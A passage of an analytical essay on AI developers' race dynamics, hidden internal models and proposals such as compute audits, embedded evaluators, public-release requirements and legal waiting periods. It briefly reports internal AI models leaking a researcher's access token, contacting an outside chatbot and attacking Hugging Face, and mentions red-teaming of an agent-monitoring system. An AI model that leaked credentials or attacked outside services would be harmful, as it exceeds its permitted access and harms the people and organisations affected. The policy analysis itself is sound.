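Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1958, an American intelligence estimate judged that some of the countries that later objected to the first American and Soviet draft could build nuclear weapons within a decade. These countries wanted something in return for giving up that option, and the final 1968 text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. Both sides knew roughly how large the gap between them was, and everybody knew which countries already had the bomb.

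AI developers may not know even that much. The developer in the example above could be nine months ahead or three months behind, so it can't tell whether to offer technology or ask for it. A pact in which the laggard stops and the leader continues is very hard to negotiate if both companies think they are the leader.

Telling each other where they stand wouldn't solve the problem, because both developers have reasons to lie, so their claims are worth little without evidence. In the Goldilocks example, a leader that is one discovery ahead would like the laggard to think the gap is two, so that the laggard gives up. A laggard that is three behind would also like the leader to think the gap is two, so that the leader keeps sharing.

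A leader's uncertainty about the size of its lead could occasionally help preserve the pact. A leader that knows it is three discoveries ahead will break the pact, but one that thinks the gap might be only two might keep it, depending on how likely it considers each gap and how much it would lose if wrong.

Stafford and Trager also test two versions in which one side can't monitor the other. In the first, the laggard can secretly continue its research. The pact can survive if transformative AI is a long way off, or if accidents are likely or severe. In the second, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader has to share one at regular intervals. That can work too, but the laggard can't tell whether a leader with nothing new to share is unlucky or cheating. In both versions, what is hidden happens after the pact begins, which is an easier problem than not knowing the gap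 at the start.

The version of the model with secret research also assumes a laggard can't make much use of hidden discoveries without being noticed. This is reasonable for commercial products, but a developer can use a hidden AI model to speed up its own research, and outsiders may not notice. In the version with secret research, as in the rest of the model, a state's discoveries never speed up its later research, so the analysis leaves out the main reward for cheating in AI.

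### Showing strength without giving it away

Armed forces have long faced the same problem with secret weapons. Green and Long (2017) explain in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a capability nobody knows about can't deter anyone. An adversary may not believe a government that claims to have the capability without demonstrating it, but a demonstration may help the adversary find a way to counter it.

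During the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried ballistic missiles. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. When a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union did so, and the United States needed years to recover part of the capability. While it was secret, the capability would have been valuable in a war but had no influence on Soviet policy. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's longer study, describes rivals who don't know about such capabilities as "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power".

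Green and Long (2019), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, find that states in a long peacetime rivalry sometimes have good reasons to reveal a secret capability. They are more likely to reveal it when they could find another way to do the same thing, and when the adversary probably could not respond. OpenAI's release of Astra fits the first condition, since the company had a stronger model in reserve.

Whoever holds a secret can also reveal only part of it. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false information about how they worked. By 1988, the CIA had found no evidence that the Soviet Union had a system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes the general point that a state can show what a weapon does while keeping the technical details secret.

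AI developers can easily show rivals what a hidden model can do without revealing how they trained it, as OpenAI did with its next model in its Navier–Stokes announcement. But a demonstration like this gives only half of the information needed for bargaining, because the size of the gap between developers also depends on what the rivals have kept hidden.

Another of Holmes's objections to extreme secrecy is that a weapon tends to disappoint in battle if its users have never practised with it. This doesn't apply to a hidden AI model, because staff use it every day and get better with practice.

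A rival also can't counter a better AI model the way the Soviet Union countered submarine tracking. It would have to catch up by copying the method, hiring people who know it, stealing the model or spending more on its own. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that a state may reveal a weapon precisely to make competitors spend money on defences, which can be a gain for a military planner. In AI, a rival that reacted to a demonstration would probably spend the money on more capable models instead, and might drop some of its human checks to get them sooner.

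### A lead that grows in secret

A supporter of secrecy could reply that a developer doesn't need to influence anyone yet. A hidden AI model can help build a better model, whereas secrecy did not itself improve the United States' submarine tracking. Showing its strength early would only warn its rivals, so the developer could keep using each model to improve the next and reveal nothing until its lead was too large for their response to matter.

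Liberty puts the main question as whether a private lead "compounds faster than it diffuses". In simple terms,

next month's lead = this month's lead × (1 + c − d),

where c is the share by which the lead grows because better models speed up the leader's research, and d is the share that rivals win back by copying, hiring or theft. If c is 10% and d is 5%, a six-month lead doubles in about 14 months. With the two values swapped, it halves in about the same time. Nobody has measured either value for AI.

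The value of c depends on how much faster the leader is than its rivals, who have hidden models too. Suppose the leader works at twice the old pace of research and its rival at 1.8 times. After a year, the lead has grown by 2.4 months of progress at the old pace, which the rival could cover in about six weeks. If the rival were still working at the old pace, the lead would have grown by a full year. A secret runaway lead therefore requires one developer to get much more out of its models than any other.

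Some evidence suggests that AI can speed up more than writing research code. OpenAI says its models helped design its Jalapeño chip. On selected parts of AI models, AI-written programs for the chip ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as existing versions by human experts. Computing power is one of the main limits on research, so gains like these could keep a lead growing even after coding is no longer the bottleneck.

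But people were still doing essential parts of the work in mid-2026. Researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI expects the work that is hardest to automate to become an important limit on progress. The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so this limit may not last.

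Keeping the lead hidden would be hard as well. Many employees would know that research had suddenly sped up, and some might leak it or move to a rival. Outsiders can see new data centres in satellite images. The developer would also need money from customers and investors.

A secret runaway lead is still possible. The developer could keep selling older models. A new data centre looks much the same from above whether it serves customers or runs research agents. People might not believe an employee who went public, since they have heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

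A developer that relied more on AI agents would also have to trust fewer people with the secret. It can record everything the agents do, prevent them from leaving and erase their memories. But agents can still expose information. OpenAI's internal models have contacted an outside chatbot and published a researcher's access token.

Another problem with the plan is that the developer has to know when its lead has become decisive. That depends on how far its rivals have got, and they may be hiding their best models for the same reason. A developer that overestimated its lead could reveal its strength too early and face a rival nearly as strong.

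## Proposals to make internal progress visible

AI developers have to guess how capable their rivals' best models are, how fast those models are improving, and whether people still check the research that AI does. Executives, researchers and commentators have proposed several ways to replace these guesses with evidence. Another proposal would let developers keep their models hidden but limit how they can use those models.

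| Proposal | What others would learn | Who would learn it | Direct limit on research? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published facts about internal models | Capability, and some human gates | The public in outline, regulators in detail | No |
| Audited computing figures | How much computing power goes to making models more capable | Everyone | Only with a cap |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially capability, pace and gates | The evaluators, who publish conclusions | No |
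| Access for rivals | Capability | Competing developers | No |
| 90 days of public use first | Capability | Everyone | Yes |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Only whether the developer complies | A regulator or evaluator | Yes |

### What a rival needs to know

A developer may be willing to keep a slow approval step as long as its rival does too. It then needs to know that the rival still has that step, which test scores don't show. Learning the rival's exact capability could even make the developer less careful, since in some of the game-theoretic models, close races were more dangerous when developers could see each other's capabilities.

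A developer that fears losing its market position needs to know how fast a rival's models are improving. Knowing about the rival's gates won't reassure it, because the rival can keep every gate and still get ahead by buying more chips. Two developers that have agreed to limit how fast their models improve also need to know each other's pace, but not how each other's models work.

Knowing how capable competitors' models are matters most when a developer's promise depends on who is ahead, as Anthropic's commitment to delay does. Even then, Anthropic would only need to know whether a competitor is close to having a similar model.

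None of this information encourages restraint if the news about competitors is bad. Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer could point to competitors with weaker internal governance to argue that its own is good enough. Developers would then still remove their gates, but in response to evidence about competitors rather than pre-emptively.

### Published facts about internal models

Charnock and colleagues want developers to report on their internal models every 90 days, or sooner if they start using them in a significantly different way. The reports would cover four categories:

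- **Capabilities:** scores on a few tests relevant to AI research, and how internal models differ from public ones.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, and how much of that work people review.
- **Safety measures:** how the company monitors its models, and how it has tested the monitoring.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

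If companies object to the full list, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items: the behaviours a company monitors and its planned responses, the ways internal models outperform public ones, the safety measures in place, and the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. None of these items measures the pace of internal progress, though a rival could estimate it by comparing successive reports.

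Reports like these would take fairly little extra work, because developers already prepare much of the material for release documents and regulators. But outsiders can't easily check them. Charnock and colleagues think developers have little reason to mislead, since a false statement would leave a written record that regulators could use later. This is less reassuring for competitors, because they could lose their position long before a regulator acted.

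They also suggest that figures on human review might belong in private reports to regulators, because publishing them could reveal embarrassing gaps. A regulator might then know that every company had kept its human review steps, while each company still suspected the others of dropping theirs.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that each company log how it uses its chips, have an auditor check the log, and publish the share used for each purpose. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on research into more capable models and 19% on serving customers. These shares would indicate how much effort a company puts into research but not how fast that research progresses, since a company with better AI agents would get more research out of the same chips.

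Larsen and Dean would also limit how much computing power can go to this kind of research. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Charnock and colleagues raise the concern that news of a big shift towards internal research could push competitors to speed up. The cap would help with this too, because a published figure below the limit would be evidence of restraint.

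A company could cheat by labelling capability research as safety research or customer service. In a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A developer would agree not to train a model below a certain perplexity until people could better understand and monitor AI. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) add that companies could game the measure, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the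 letter Z. They still consider it harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe.

### Evaluators who can vouch for a developer

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading AI company give outside assessors ongoing, employee-like access. The assessors would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called such access the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

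Anthropic began giving METR access to its internal AI tools in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators got workspace and company equipment, but that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

An evaluator can see a company's confidential information and publish only a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) justifies this arrangement by saying that the company considers information about its training and computing power too sensitive to publish.

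Requirements for human approval are the easiest thing for an evaluator to vouch for. A developer can say that a person approves every large training run without revealing how the training works, and an evaluator could check this against approval records and by talking to staff. An evaluator can also test whether a safeguard works. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

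The pace of a company's internal progress is harder to vouch for. METR could publish its estimate of Anthropic's pace but not most of the evidence behind it, so a rival has to trust METR's judgement. A company can publish its own test scores to show capability, but an evaluator with broad enough access could also vouch that the company has no better model in reserve.

The evaluator would also have to report often. If it reported every 90 days, a company could drop a gate the day after a report and work faster for three months before its rivals found out. In Fudenberg and Koh's September model, restraint can break down because a rival's progress stays hidden for too long. A contract could require the evaluator to confirm each week that the agreed gates are still in place. A missing confirmation would then alert the other companies, even if the evaluator couldn't explain why it was missing.

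*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. METR works in a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and accepts free use of the companies' models, which Gyges considers a form of payment. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can end its arrangement with METR at any time.

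Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Giving evaluators free access to models for research creates a smaller conflict of interest than paying them a fee would, but the developer's power to end that access is a serious weakness. A rival deciding whether to keep a safety requirement that puts it at a disadvantage needs to know that the evaluator will still have access next month. A law could fix this by requiring developers to provide access, as Amodei now proposes.

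Staffing would still be a problem. If METR placed six people in each of four companies, it would need 24, about two-thirds of its workforce. Using one evaluation organization for all four companies would make its statements comparable, but it would know every company's secrets and would have to keep its teams from sharing them. Several organizations using the same standards might be more practical, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture.

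### Giving rivals the model itself

A more radical proposal would require developers to offer any model they use internally to researchers at competing companies. Those researchers could test the model themselves and use it to speed up their own work, as its developer does. A company that could count on access to its rivals' best tools would have less reason to drop its own checks for fear that a rival was secretly ahead.

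A developer that could use a rival's model would have less reason to build its own model for automating AI research. It could spend its money on something the rival lacked, such as better training data. Safety teams at other companies could also check the rival's model for dangerous behaviour, which might have helped with the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face.

The obvious drawback is that companies would invest less in models they had to share. Supporters largely intend this, because less investment in AI that does research would slow the race. The effect might be modest, though, since companies earn a lot from customers who use the same models to write ordinary software.

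In the short run, shared access would probably speed up the industry, because companies that were behind, including the least careful of them, would get better tools. It could also leave more companies close to the lead, which would make a joint slowdown harder to agree on.

Developers could also get around the rule by offering rivals a weakened version of the model or charging a price that nobody would pay. To prevent this, a regulator would have to compare the version offered to rivals with the one used internally, and probably set the price. Most governments don't have the technical staff to do this.

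### Public release before research use

Patel would go further and ban developers from using a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. He hopes this would help companies find alignment problems, alert the public and governments to what AI can do, stop any one company from gaining too much power, and reduce racing.

A company's rivals would get at least three months' notice before it could use a new model to speed up its research. The company could still keep a better model in reserve, but it couldn't use that model to build the next one, so it couldn't secretly gain a runaway lead.

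If a company took six weeks to prepare a release, a new model could begin research about 19 weeks after its training ended. Each day saved on preparation would let the model start a day earlier, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to shorten its release tests.

Many people worry more that some models are too dangerous to release at all. Patel answers that such models are also too dangerous to use for building their successors. This argument is persuasive if the danger lies in the model's own aims, but weaker if the danger is misuse. A company knows its researchers and can log what they do, whereas strangers can keep trying to trick a public model, so a model could be safe enough for staff but still too easy for criminals to exploit if released.

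*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives a different argument for keeping the gap between internal use and public release small. A model that automates AI research inside a company influences the goals of later models. If its own goals are bad, pausing to test a much later model before release may be too late. Delaying public release doesn't address the earlier internal use, and it gives society less time to understand what is coming.

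The essay tentatively recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it favours releasing them publicly before using them for internal research, much as Patel does. Giving access only to selected partners would miss most of the benefits.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A release pause alone is the kind of delay the essay warns about, but Anthropic also postponed a training run and adopted the 14-day wait, so it is slowing some of its internal work too.

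According to the essay, delaying release reduces the risk of misuse in the short term, but the effect over the next one to five years is less certain. Defenders also need access to strong models, and a sudden jump in public capability after a long delay could catch everyone unprepared. A company could instead keep its public models permanently well behind its internal ones, so that selected defenders always had better tools than attackers. The essay describes this approach as possible but very costly, and it would take a lot of discipline.

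According to the essay, the biggest disadvantage of public release may be that it helps other developers, who can use a new model in their research or train their own models on its answers (distillation). A foreign company not covered by the law could start on the first day, while the model's American developer would have to wait 90 days.

Patel suggests public models could refuse to do advanced AI research. Refusals might limit how much the models help foreign companies, although they wouldn't stop distillation of the models' other skills. Refusals would also prevent rivals from testing how good the models are at AI research, the skill rivals most need to know about. An evaluator could measure that skill on the internal version and publish the score, so Patel's proposal would work better with embedded evaluators than alone.

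### A legal wait that keeps models hidden

Patel's rule amends a proposal Amodei made in November. Under Amodei's version, a developer would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. The developer wouldn't have to release the model or tell its rivals anything about it.

Rivals would still gain some reassurance, because no competitor could lawfully use a major new model for capability research until at least 60 days after training it. A developer worried about a hidden lead could rule out the worst case if it trusted someone to check compliance.

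Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days. With a 60-day wait, its researchers could use the newest model only a third of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always be one model behind. How much either wait slowed their work would depend on how much better each new model was than the last.

Two estimates suggest the overall delay would be modest. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement adds little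 confidence.

Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals wouldn't provide that much time. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, supports the idea of a waiting period but would make it longer. The group had already discussed a much stricter version in August, in which only AI trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

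Lifland's larger objection is that Amodei seems to think slowing down in the United States alone could make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making AI safe enough will take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so it will probably require an international agreement. He wants AI research to pause as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, whereas Amodei rejects a pause. Lifland would also rather cap computing power for research than block models that pass capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, as Amodei proposes.

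A common objection to any American rule is that it would help China catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil or steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is its computing power for AI, which is about nine times China's, and that a delay of a few months wouldn't remove it. The paper also considers what would happen if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its chips and American companies couldn't.

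These replies work better for Amodei's wait than for Patel's rule or shared access. The wait would delay American models, while the other two proposals would give more people, possibly including foreign developers, access to the newest ones.

### Defining internal use

A developer could evade most of these rules by redefining terms. Anthropic's own 14-day wait, for example, covers only "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Anthropic could use a new model for safety research or ordinary engineering during those two weeks, and some of that work might also make the next model more capable.

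annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a stricter design. The developer would send an auditor a hash of each new version of a model, which is a short code computed from the model's exact contents. It couldn't use that version for anything except safety testing until the waiting period was over, starting at perhaps 10 days and rising to as many as 90.

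The hash protects trade secrets well, because an auditor can use it to confirm which version a company is running without seeing how the model works. But a hash can't reveal a model the company never registered. To find one, the auditor would also need records of what the company's chips were doing, such as the logs Larsen and Dean propose.

A company might also improve its model in many small steps and claim that no single step was big enough to trigger the wait. In annawang's design, the rule applies once any version is substantially more capable than the last model that completed a wait, so small improvements would add up. The company would first judge for itself whether the rule applied, and would face a penalty if it claimed an exemption and later found that it was wrong.

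Continued training doesn't count as internal use in this design, so a company could keep improving a model while earlier versions waited. annawang considered blocking that too, but thinks companies would then submit fewer versions for testing. The design also bars companies from using a new model for any other safety research during the wait. Anthropic's narrower wording allows that work, but somebody has to decide which research counts as safety research.
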